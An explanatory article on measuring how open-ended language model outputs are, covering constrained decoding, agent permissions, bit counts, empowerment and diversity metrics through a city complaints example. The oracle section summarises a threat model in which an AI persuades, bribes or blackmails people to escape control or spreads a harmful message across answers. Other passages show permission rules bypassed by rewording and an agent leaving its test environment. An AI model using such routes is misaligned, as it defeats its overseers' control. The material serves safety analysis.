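# Measuring how open-ended a language model's outputs are, from forced choice to free generation

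## What makes an output constrained or open

A large language model continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Developers build very different products on this mechanism. Some accept only a single word from a short list, while others pass everything the model writes to software that carries it out. Output openness is how freely the output can vary, given the system's design and the model's behaviour. It is unrelated to open weights, which are model parameters that have been published. Openness matters to people who test or regulate these systems because a test built for one-word answers may reveal little about a model that writes letters or makes payments.

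### How a model produces text

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

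A decoding rule then selects one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same model and prompt yield the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" would come up about 15% of the time. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The selected token is added to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. A sampled reply is therefore one draw from a distribution over many possible replies.

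The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text. In alignment tuning, developers train it first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of continuations in which people have marked the one they prefer. Alignment tuning narrows what a model writes even when no rule in the product's design does so. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that this tuning typically cuts the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step, by a factor of two to five.

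### One complaint, six designs

Suppose a city office uses a model to help with complaints. A resident writes that the city charged her twice for one parking permit, on 3 March and 5 March, and asks for the second payment back. The office could build any of the following systems around the same model.

| Design | What the model returns | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no label | "Yes" or "no" to the question of whether the claim looks fraudulent | "Yes" freezes the refund |
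| Choice among five categories | Parking, billing, roads, waste or noise | The complaint joins that department's queue |
| Form with fixed fields | Permit number, date of the second charge, amount, department | The fields go into the case database |
| Short answer | A phrase in a free-text box, in reply to a clerk's question about the date of the second charge | The clerk reads it |
| Free reply | A letter to the resident | The letter goes out, with or without a clerk's approval |
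| Agent | A series of tool calls: look up the payment, correct the account, issue the refund, send a message | Software executes each call, and the model sees the result |

A tool call is an output that a program executes, and an agent is a model that chooses such calls, often over many steps.

Cities already run both constrained and open systems. The City of San José built a language model to categorize 132,391 service requests from 2022 and 2023 that had been filed under "Other Issues". The city also turned some of the themes it found into new categories, which shows that someone has to write the list before a model can choose from it. At the open end, agents in Raleigh, North Carolina, resolve nearly half of the city's internal IT support requests without human intervention, and the city plans to extend them to services for residents (Andrews, *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services*,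 2026).

### Where a constraint can sit

The designs may be less constrained than they look in the table. Whether the yes/no label can be anything other than "yes" or "no" depends on where the office imposes the limit and whether it enforces that limit or only requests it.

The easiest way to constrain an output is to put an instruction such as "Answer only yes or no" in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Developers often put these instructions in a system prompt, which the software adds before the user's message without showing it to the user. An instruction makes some outputs more likely but doesn't rule any out. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, measured how often models fail to follow such instructions. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models received a schema (a definition of the fields an answer must contain and what each may hold) and an instruction to return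 only JSON, a text format with named fields. A program checked every reply, and 28.2% of the 3,997 attempts failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without it, the failure rate falls to 9.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5% of the time. All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed, each time with the JSON wrapped in the formatting marks that set off code in a chat window.

Those rates depend on the schema as much as on the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, mostly by running slightly over a length limit, and only 10 failed when Verma rechecked the same stored outputs against looser limits. But even the best model in the study failed some attempts, although the prompt stated all but one of the rules the program checked.

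A prompt can be made more specific by listing the options. Jurafsky and Martin give a prompt for judging a review that offers "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" and ends on an open parenthesis, which makes P or N a very likely next token. The model can still continue with something else. A forced choice, in which the result must be one of the options, requires software that ignores the written continuation and compares the probabilities of the two tokens. Not every provider makes that possible. According to an article that O'Reilly republished, Google returns only the 20 most likely next tokens, OpenAI returns no probabilities for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any.

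Constrained decoding enforces the limit while the model is writing. At each step, the software blocks every token that could not lead to an output of the required form. When the model reaches the department field of the complaint form, it can choose only tokens that begin one of the five department names. Commercial interfaces mostly offer this for JSON, but the technique is general. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, applied it to plain-text answers, and the O'Reilly article suggests using it to limit a model to legal chess moves. Nguyen and colleagues also separate format constraints, which fix the structure, from validity constraints, which rule out answers of the wrong type or length. For example, a format constraint might require a field called "date", and a validity constraint might require that field to contain a date.

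Enforcement at this level has gaps. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* both promise output that follows the schema, with the same two exceptions: the model may refuse for safety reasons, and a reply may hit its length limit before it is complete. Anthropic adds a smaller exception that could easily cause problems for the office. A listed value may come back with different capitalization, so "Parking permits" can arrive as "Parking Permits" and fail an exact comparison.

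Some limits in a schema are not enforced during decoding. Anthropic's constrained decoding does not support maximum values, so if a schema caps a refund field at 100 dollars, most of Anthropic's software helpers remove the cap from the schema and add it to the field's description, which the model can read but may not follow. Helpers that validate responses then check the finished output against the original cap.

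A check after generation enforces a rule by blocking outputs that fail, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ever produce one that passes. Verma's program sent each error back to the model and allowed up to three more tries, and 948 of 973 runs finished. Each run had three steps, so it needed at least three attempts. Haiku 4.5 averaged 9.36 attempts per completed run, and 24 of its 166 runs never finished. However, a later check can cover rules that constrained decoding cannot, such as one that compares two fields. The office could use one to require that the refund equal the second charge.

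A person can also do the checking. *ECC Launches First-In-Region Chat Technology for 311 City Services* describes a City of Cincinnati chat that guides residents through preset pathways, after which trained staff confirm that each request is going to the right department before any service begins.

The most important limits on an agent are its list of tools and the permissions attached to them. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. A developer can deny a tool outright, so that the model never sees it. A narrower rule keeps the tool available but blocks particular calls when the model attempts them, and an "ask" rule holds a call until a person confirms it.

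Narrow rules are the weaker kind. Anthropic warns that a rule matching the text of a command is not a security boundary, because a different wording can run the same program. For example, a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push" does not catch "git -C . push". The complaints agent cannot issue refunds if it has no refund tool, whatever a complaint tells it to do. But if it has a general tool for editing the payments database and a list of forbidden phrases, the office is relying on having thought of every phrase. Constrained decoding does not help much here. Anthropic's strict mode for tools guarantees that a refund call has the right fields of the right type, but the call can still pay the wrong resident.

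### Four things that come apart

People use "constrained" and "open" for at least four different properties of a system, and the complaints office example shows how easily people can mistake one for another.

The permitted output set contains every output the design allows. Blocking a token, adding a later check or removing a tool shrinks this set, but giving an instruction does not. The acceptable output set contains every output that would count as correct or good for the task, whether or not the design allows it. The generation space consists of the distinct outputs a given model would produce for a given prompt. The downstream effect is what an output changes in the world before a person or another check intervenes.

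Designers want the permitted set to contain the acceptable one, but it may not. In their analysis of accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues have to assume that the correct answer *Y\** is in the set of answers that satisfy the constraint (*Y\** ∈ 𝒴<sub>C</sub>). They note that this usually holds when the constraint fixes only the format and leaves the answer field free, but can fail when the constraint rules out the answer by its meaning. If the resident had complained about a broken playground swing, none of the five categories would fit, and a forced choice would always return a valid but wrong department. In a milder case from Verma's data, a GPT-5.6 model was asked for an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. It returned "888_7th_avenue", which is faithful to the name but breaks a rule that identifiers must start with a letter.

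The acceptable set and the generation space can differ in either direction. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, write the relation between their sizes as

|G<sub>m</sub>(p)| = |G<sub>t</sub>(p)| + ε<sub>m</sub>(p),

where *p* is the prompt, G<sub>t</sub> the space of all correct outputs, G<sub>m</sub> the space of outputs that model *m* could generate, and ε the mismatch. On creative tasks ε tends to be negative: many good outputs exist, and models keep producing similar ones. On factual questions it can be positive, when a model gives varied answers and only one is right. The formula compares sizes only, which is a real limitation. A model that answers "3 March" every time the clerk asks for the date of the second charge has a generation space of one, the question has one right answer, ε is zero, and the model is wrong. Nor can anyone inspect the generation space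 directly. Researchers have to infer it from samples or from the model's internal states.

The clerk's question also shows that an open format may produce little variety. The free-text box permits any text, but only "5 March" and its rewordings are acceptable, and a competent model will rarely write anything else. If the model makes a mistake, the clerk can correct it in a minute using the payment record. The yes/no label permits only two outputs, fewer than any other design in the table, but a wrong "yes" stops a payment that the city owes. That harm depends on how the office uses the label. If a clerk checked every "yes" before the office froze a payment, most of the harm would be avoided, even though the permitted set and the model's behaviour would stay the same. The free reply permits any letter, but the model may write nearly the same apology to everyone, and a letter that promises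 a refund matters more if no clerk reads it before it is sent.

The office therefore has no single answer to "how open is this system?", and what it should do about openness depends on evidence. It needs to know whether openness can be measured at all, since the permitted outputs can sometimes be counted but the full range of possible generations can never be seen. It also needs to know whether format changes behaviour. If a model gave the same judgements and refused the same requests in a label, a letter and a tool call, the office could choose among the six designs for convenience, and a test of one would serve for all. More freedom does not always mean more risk, as the frozen refund shows, though one invented case is not enough to establish how often this is true. The office must also decide how to test each kind of output before it switches a system on, and a method that scores five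 categories well may offer no obvious way to score a letter.

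## Theory: counting what a design allows

A developer can sometimes calculate exactly how many outputs a design permits without running the model. The complaints office's yes/no label permits two outputs, while a letter permits so many that the number is readable only as a logarithm.

### Bits

A permitted set of *N* outputs has a size of log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of outputs. An alphabet of *s* symbols allows *s<sup>n</sup>* strings of length *n*, which gives *n* log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits. The measure goes back to the engineer Ralph Hartley. *Information*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, explains part of his reasoning. Four symbols from a two-letter alphabet and two symbols from a four-letter alphabet both allow 16 strings, so a measure based on the number of possibilities has to give them the same value. Logarithms also let a developer add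 the sizes of a form's fields. A field with three options and a field with five together allow 15 combinations, and log<sub>2</sub> 3 + log<sub>2</sub> 5 = log<sub>2</sub> 15.

| Design | Permitted outputs | Size in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no label | 2 | 1 |
| Five categories, or a five-point scale | 5 | 2.32 |
| Form with 3 decisions and 5 urgency levels | 15 | 3.91 |
| Form with permit number, date, amount and department | 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 51 |
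| 30 steps by an agent with 20 tools that take no arguments | 1.1 × 10<sup>39</sup> | 130 |
| 3 decisions, 5 urgency levels and a free "reason" of 50 tokens | 1.5 × 10<sup>251</sup> | 834 |
| Letter of 500 tokens | 10<sup>2500</sup> | 8,300 |

The rows with free text assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token adds 16.6 bits. Allowing reasons of any length up to 50 tokens, instead of exactly 50, increases the number of possible outputs by only about one part in 100,000. The four-field form assumes an eight-digit permit number, a date within one year, an amount of up to 100 dollars in whole cents and one of five departments.

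Suppose the office starts with the 15-output form, on which the model chooses a decision (refund, refuse or refer to a clerk) and an urgency from one to five. A clerk could read every possible form in a minute or two. Then the clerks ask for a short explanation, so a developer adds a "reason" field with a limit of 50 tokens. The permitted set grows from 3.91 bits to about 834 bits, and the new field accounts for more than 99% of that total, even though the schema has only three fields, two of them fixed lists, and every output still passes validation. The reason field is also long enough to hold another resident's address if a malicious complaint gets the model to copy one.

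The whole four-field form allows about as many possible outputs as three tokens of free text. This holds only if the software enforces the limits on each field. If the schema declares the permit number as plain text instead of requiring eight digits, the form has a second, unintended free-text field.

### The model underneath the ceiling

These counts treat a likely output and a nearly impossible one alike. Entropy takes the model's probabilities into account:

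H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all outputs and *p* is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, H comes out in bits. With natural logarithms it comes out in nats, and exp(H) is then the effective number of outputs, the number of equally likely outputs that would be just as uncertain.

In the toy example "So long and thanks for", the four possible next words have an entropy of 1.21 nats, or 1.75 bits, so the effective number of outputs is about 3.4. At a temperature of 0.1, that number drops to about 1.2. The permitted set is four words, or 2 bits, in both cases.

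The effective number cannot exceed the permitted number. Entropy is the average of log(1/*p*), weighted by *p*. Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is at most the logarithm of the weighted average of 1/*p*. That weighted average is Σ *p* × (1/*p*), which equals the number of outputs with nonzero probability and so is at most *N*. Entropy therefore cannot exceed log *N*, and it equals log *N* only when all *N* outputs are equally likely.

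This ceiling applies only when something enforces the limit, and an instruction in the prompt does not enforce it. Unlike a measurement of the model, an enforced ceiling remains valid when the model changes. A choice among five categories cannot exceed 2.32 bits, whatever the model version, prompt or temperature.

For free text, the ceiling is usually far too high to describe what a model does. Nearly all of the 10<sup>250</sup> possible reasons are gibberish. If only two tokens were plausible at each of the 50 steps, the entropy would be 50 bits instead of 830, which is still about 10<sup>15</sup> effective outputs. Estimating the real branching factor requires samples from the model.

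Entropy can also differ depending on whether it is measured for one prompt or across many, though the ceiling is 2.32 bits per label in both cases. Under greedy decoding, the same complaint always gets the same category, so the entropy for any single complaint is zero. Categories vary over a day's mail, so each one can still convey up to 2.32 bits to a reader. An office can use the entropy for a single complaint to check whether treatment is consistent, and the entropy of the whole day's output to assess how much information the model could pass on.

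### Why bits do not measure risk

An agent that takes 30 steps, choosing each time among 20 tools without arguments, has about 130 bits of permitted output. Eight tokens of free text have more. This count doesn't measure the effects of an output, since the agent might use its tools to refund a charge, close an account or delete a record, while eight tokens of text are only a few words.

The mismatch arises because bits measure only how many alternatives there are, not what each one does. If a developer replaces a tool that sends a standard apology with one that erases the resident's file, the agent still has 20 tools and 130 bits. A large count doesn't imply a large effect either. An 8,300-bit letter changes nothing if a clerk reads it and throws it away.

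A measure of downstream effect has to start from the changes that outputs make. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed one for animals and robots. They treated an agent's actions as a signal, the environment as a noisy channel, and the later state of the agent's sensors as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the later state can contain about the actions:

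E = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here A is a sequence of *n* actions, S is what the sensors register afterwards, and I is mutual information. H(S) is high when many outcomes are possible. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the actions are known, so subtracting it removes the randomness the agent does not control. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

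*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a later introduction to the subject, shows that when every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent with 100 actions that all lead to the same result has 6.64 bits of permitted output and no empowerment. Noise also lowers empowerment. A switch that does what the agent chose 90% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, gives the agent 0.53 bits instead of 1.

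In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay where it is, and whose sensor reports its position. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, or 11.6 bits. But many sequences end in the same place (left then right is the same as right then left), so the agent can reach only 61 cells, and its empowerment is 5.93 bits. When the researchers added a box that the agent could push, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end up in the same cell with the box in different places. When they removed the box's position from the sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits, although the agent could still push the box.

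For the complaints agent, empowerment corrects part of what is wrong with the bit count. Looking up a payment changes nothing in the accounts, so many of the agent's 30-step sequences leave the accounts in the same state. If a developer swaps the lookup tools for refund tools, the agent's power over the accounts increases, while the bit count stays at 130.

However, empowerment cannot exceed the size of the permitted set, because the later state cannot contain more information about the actions than the actions themselves do. A yes/no label therefore has at most 1 bit of empowerment, whether "yes" freezes one refund or stops every payment the city makes. The measure discounts outputs that have no effect, but it does not weigh effects by how much they matter.

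It can still reveal when a single output opens up many others. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested this on the administration pages of a simulated online shop. They changed the site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. With no built-in information about what a login was or that it mattered, the estimator gave typing valid credentials an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The negative figure is a side effect of the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a username achieves nothing alone.

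### Why empowerment is hard to compute

The grid is easy because its rules are known and its cells can be counted. For noisy environments, researchers generally use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences, shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average, and repeats until the value settles. This requires the probability of every result for every sequence, and the complaints agent has 10<sup>39</sup> sequences. Even in robotics, *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as requiring too much computation to run while a robot is operating.

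Some researchers simplify the environment instead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats it as a linear system with Gaussian noise, for which the capacity has a known solution. This approximation is reasonable for bodies moving through space, but it's hard to see an equivalent for a payments database.

The usual formula also assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, but a language-model agent reads the result of each call before choosing the next. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. This version is closer to how agents work, but it involves even more possibilities.

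Someone also has to decide what counts as a different state and how many steps later to look. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent's sensor records all its past actions, every sequence of actions produces a different state, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. If the office included the agent's activity log in the state, the complaints agent would score the full 130 bits without touching an account. A refund to the wrong resident would not register if the office left out who received each payment.

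Text makes this worse, because many sentences can describe the same state. A method that counts strings treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two outcomes. Song and colleagues built an estimator, EELMA, that first converts each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. It then learns to pick the real later state out from decoys, and measures how much knowing the agent's action helps. In a grid game with reworded descriptions, counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits per state, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

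EELMA estimates a variant of empowerment that drops the maximum in the original definition and uses the actions the agent actually takes. This suits its purpose of comparing how capable agents are, but it is a drawback for judging risk, because an agent that has a tool for deleting records but never uses it during the test gets no score for that ability.

Results on realistic tasks were mixed. In three of the four areas of WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, estimated empowerment closely tracked agents' performance, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship. On a set of retail customer-service tasks that the models almost always failed, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls, and the estimator counted the varied error messages as influence.

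In one of the failures, a Qwen model scored well on the Reddit tasks despite doing badly at them, because 40% of its runs left the test environment for outside websites such as the real Reddit. The score therefore overstates the model's capability, but a measure of what an agent might do to the world should rise when the agent leaves the test environment.

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment does not measure indirect influence on what others believe and decide. This is a serious gap for the complaints office, because a letter has most of its effect through its reader.

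### The case for short lists of answers

Influence over readers is the main concern in the literature on oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest reward for escaping human control. At least one of its possible outputs, *e*, would eventually lead people to release it, perhaps through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so the oracle will output *e* if it is free to.

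Their "low-bandwidth oracle" must choose its answer from a list *L*, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". If *e* is not in *L*, the oracle cannot escape by answering, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. For questions that need more general answers, they suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing only shorter messages.

This argument is attractive because it does not require understanding the model. But its claims about what a system can convey and what it can cause need different support. The limit on what it can convey follows from arithmetic, since one choice from a list of *m* answers conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits. A single "no" therefore cannot contain a persuasive letter or a resident's bank details. The limit on what it can cause depends entirely on whether *L* leaves out every dangerous answer.

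#### Who writes the list

A person can check the whole list of possible outputs only if it is short. A clerk can read all 15 outputs of the form with decisions and urgency levels, but reading every output of the four-field form at one per second would take 58 million years. For that form, the office can only check rules, such as a maximum refund, and those rules may not cover everything that could go wrong.

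The list must also not contain free text written by the model. Suppose the model drafts 32 standard letters and then picks one for each complaint. Each pick conveys only 5 bits, but the letters could hold up to 266,000 bits of the model's writing. Whoever approves them is reading free text and is as open to persuasion as the reader of any other letter. San José did a milder version of this when it used a model to find themes for new complaint categories. Short category names leave little room for manipulation, but the model still influenced which options existed.

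#### What repeated answers add up to

Because bits accumulate, doubling the time available roughly squares the number of possible messages, as Shannon (1948) observed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But a list *L* of safe answers does not guarantee that every pair in *L* × *L* is safe, so the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message.

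The paper allows the split only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. It also requires that an oracle optimize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise a single oracle could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking replies.

The office would soon pass any such threshold. After 1,000 complaints, its yes/no label has produced up to 1,000 bits, more than the 50-token reason field can hold. Ordinary errors in those labels can add up. If the model tends to label claims from one neighbourhood as fraudulent, the office has in practice stopped paying refunds there, even though each frozen refund may look like an isolated mistake. A hidden message in the labels seems far-fetched because, unlike these errors, it would need both a model that plans across separate complaints and a reader who puts the labels together.

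#### What one answer can trigger

The formal model in Armstrong and O'Rourke contains only one kind of harm, which is escape. They recognize that an answer can do other things. If an oracle names the stock that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the answer true. They consider an oracle's worst questions to be those where giving an answer turns an unlikely outcome into a likely one. To avoid them, they recommend questions that are "top answer preserving":

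argmax E(R(*o′*) | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(R(*o′*)),

where R(*o′*) is the reward for answer *o′* and ∅ is a blank answer. In other words, the best answer when the oracle stays silent should still be the best answer when it speaks.

Their simulation of another design shows how much an answer can affect the outcome. A small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever a forecast became public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), so an oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts has an incentive to forecast 10.5.

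The experiment tested a "counterfactual oracle", which removes this incentive by rewarding only the forecasts that nobody sees. The error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones. A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length because its safety comes from how it is rewarded, not from limiting it to a list of answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that length matters without such a safeguard because an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing can choose the wording that makes its prediction come true.

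An oracle limited to a short list of answers can't choose its wording, but it still chooses which answer to give. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, accepts that a low-bandwidth oracle's answer is still a self-confirming prediction, and argues only that having few possible answers limits the damage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists predictions that change their own outcomes among the fundamental issues with oracles.

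The complaints office could run into this problem even with a label that can only be "yes" or "no". Suppose the label predicts whether a resident will complain again, and the office puts everyone labelled "yes" in a slower queue. Some of them then complain again because of the wait, so the label looks accurate in the records. Neither word is dangerous in itself, and limiting the length of the output would not prevent the problem.

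As with the frozen refund, the harm comes from what the office connects to the label, and closed outputs in deployed systems have caused harm through similar connections. So the office cannot vet a list of answers just by reading it. It has to check what would happen if each answer were wrong once, and if it were wrong for every complaint that week. It has to check again whenever a developer connects the label to something new. A "yes" that used to send a case to a clerk might now close an account, even though the size of the permitted set is still 1 bit.

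## Statistical measures: estimating openness from a model's samples

The 8,300-bit ceiling on a 500-token letter gives almost no information about the letters a model actually writes. To learn about those, the office has to give the model the same complaint many times and estimate the generation space from the replies. The estimate depends heavily on when two replies count as different, and the main measures use different criteria for this.

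### Ten replies to one question

Suppose a clerk asks for the date of the second charge, and a developer samples ten replies. Six give 5 March, three give 3 March, and one states that the city charged the resident only once. Each reply is worded differently.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about each token it wrote. For a reply of *N* tokens, where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of token *t*,

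perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>t</sub>*).

If "5 March" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its perplexity is 1.58, so the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had 1.58 equally likely options. Researchers often compute perplexity on human-written text to measure how well a model predicts it. Perplexity indicates how freely a model writes only when it is computed on the model's own samples. Even then, it reflects variation in wording as well as in meaning. A model that is certain of the date but might write "5 March", "March 5" or "the fifth of March" has a higher perplexity than one that always writes "5 March".

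Semantic entropy measures how much a model's replies vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. The developer samples replies, puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over the groups. Here the groups contain 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the replies, which gives 1.30 bits, or an effective number of 2.5 meanings. Treating every distinct wording as a separate output would give 3.32 bits, or an effective number of ten. This example counts replies, while the version Yu and colleagues describe adds up the model's probabilities for the replies in each group.

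EigenScore does without groups. It starts by converting each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It then measures how widely the *K* replies spread:

E = (1/*K*) log det(Σ + α*I*).

Σ is the *K* × *K* covariance matrix of the embeddings, *I* is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when replies coincide. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which measures the spread in one direction, so the score rises when the replies lie further apart or differ in more ways.

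Suppose α is 0.001 and the three meanings in the ten replies lie at right angles to each other. Two eigenvalues are 4.07 and 1.33, the other eight are zero, and the score is −5.36. Ten identical replies would score −6.91, and ten unrelated ones would score −0.69. The scores depend on α, so only comparisons between them are informative.

Unlike semantic entropy, EigenScore depends on how far apart the embeddings are. A real embedding would probably place "5 March" and "3 March" close together, since they differ by one digit. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. If the two dates had a similarity of 0.95, the EigenScore would fall to −5.63, while the semantic entropy would stay at 1.30 bits. Semantic entropy suits the clerk's question better, because the two dates refer to different payments.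 EigenScore is useful for letters, which nearly always differ in some detail, because it doesn't require deciding which ones have the same meaning.

### The branching factor

A longer text has more entropy because it has more tokens, so comparing a phrase with a letter requires a per-token measure. The branching factor is one such measure. It treats generation as a path down a tree, where every possible next token is a branch.

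If H is the entropy of the whole output in nats, the effective number of outputs is exp(H). A perfectly balanced tree with *B* branches at each of *N* steps has *B<sup>N</sup>* endpoints. Setting the two equal gives

*B<sup>N</sup>* = exp(H), so *B* = exp(H/*N*).

Nobody can compute H for a letter directly, because that would require the probability of every possible letter. *LLM Probability Concentration* estimates H from 50 samples per prompt. For short outputs, it calculates the entropy over the available tokens at each step and averages the results. For longer ones, it uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model selected, which takes much less computation and approaches the same average as the text gets longer. In that case, the branching factor is the geometric mean of the samples' perplexities.

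They compared base models, which have had no alignment tuning, with tuned versions from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random characters. Alignment tuning usually reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold, but the reduction could be larger at the first positions in the output, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 in some cases.

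If those opening values lasted for a whole 500-token letter, a branching factor of 12 would give about 1,790 bits, and 1.2 would give about 130. These totals are only illustrative, because the values hold only at the start. But even 130 bits correspond to more than 10<sup>39</sup> effective letters. A low branching factor is therefore compatible with a large number of distinct texts, though a resident would regard most of them as the same letter.

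The branching factor tends to fall as the text proceeds, in base and tuned models alike. It also fell for random characters, which suggests that the decline isn't due only to meaning, such as the end of a story depending on its beginning. When the researchers replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. They conclude that models narrow their own options by conditioning on what they have already written, and that alignment tuning separately lowers the branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

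Unexpected information can widen a model's options again. In a small test, models received a task, a partial plan and one message about the environment. The branching factor was higher after a message that part of the plan had become impossible than after a message that everything was going as expected, though the difference was smaller in heavily tuned models. This is a reason to sample the complaints agent's actions after a failed payment lookup as well as on runs where every tool works.

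The training stage that narrows outputs most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate stages, training on example responses reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and training on preferences reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. A base model's outputs can also narrow without further training. When a small tuned model supplied single words at points where a large base model's predictions were uncertain, the large model's branching factor dropped. This suggests that base models can already produce narrow continuations and that tuning makes these continuations more likely.

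Changing the temperature has less effect when a model's distribution is narrow. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 and no longer excluding the least likely tokens lowered the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science exam questions from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered its tuned version's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The pattern is not universal, since a tuned 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%. The gap in branching factor between base and tuned models also depends on the sampling settings. At the lower temperature, the two 70-billion-parameter models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28 on these questions, much less than a twofold difference.

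Branching factors are not comparable between model families that divide text into tokens of different lengths, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer choices per sentence. *LLM Probability Concentration* therefore relies on ratios between base and tuned versions that share a vocabulary. The branching factor is also an average, so it doesn't show where the choices occur. A model that picks among four first tokens and then has no choice about the second has a branching factor of 2, as does a model with two options at both steps.

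### Checking the measures against each other

These measures often disagree. To test them without observing the generation space, Yu and colleagues used pairs of prompts for which logic determines which prompt has the larger space. For example, a request for an email has more acceptable answers than a request for an email about a job, because every email about a job is an email. Their collection, GSSBench, contains 9,300 such pairs, built in six ways.

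| Construction | Smaller space | Larger space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complement | A poem about the moon | Anything except a poem about the moon |
| Factual question | The fastest land animal | Any land animal |
| Random choice | One of two listed colours | One of six listed colours |
| Subset | A Python program that converts CSV files to JSON | Any Python program |
| Union | An idea for a song | An idea for a song, poem, film or book |
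| Intersection | A poem in rhyming couplets of at most eight lines | Any poem |

For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten replies from five instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A measure was correct on a pair if it gave the larger space the higher value (or the lower value, for measures of similarity), so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows each measure's accuracy, with an unweighted mean over the five models.

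| Measure | What it requires | Range | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.40–0.60 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, averaged over length | Token probabilities | 0.42–0.61 | 0.50 |
| Energy, a measure of how familiar a prompt is to the model | Raw token scores | 0.43–0.59 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities and groups by meaning | 0.48–0.58 | 0.52 |
| Lexical similarity between replies | Text only | 0.52–0.67 | 0.59 |
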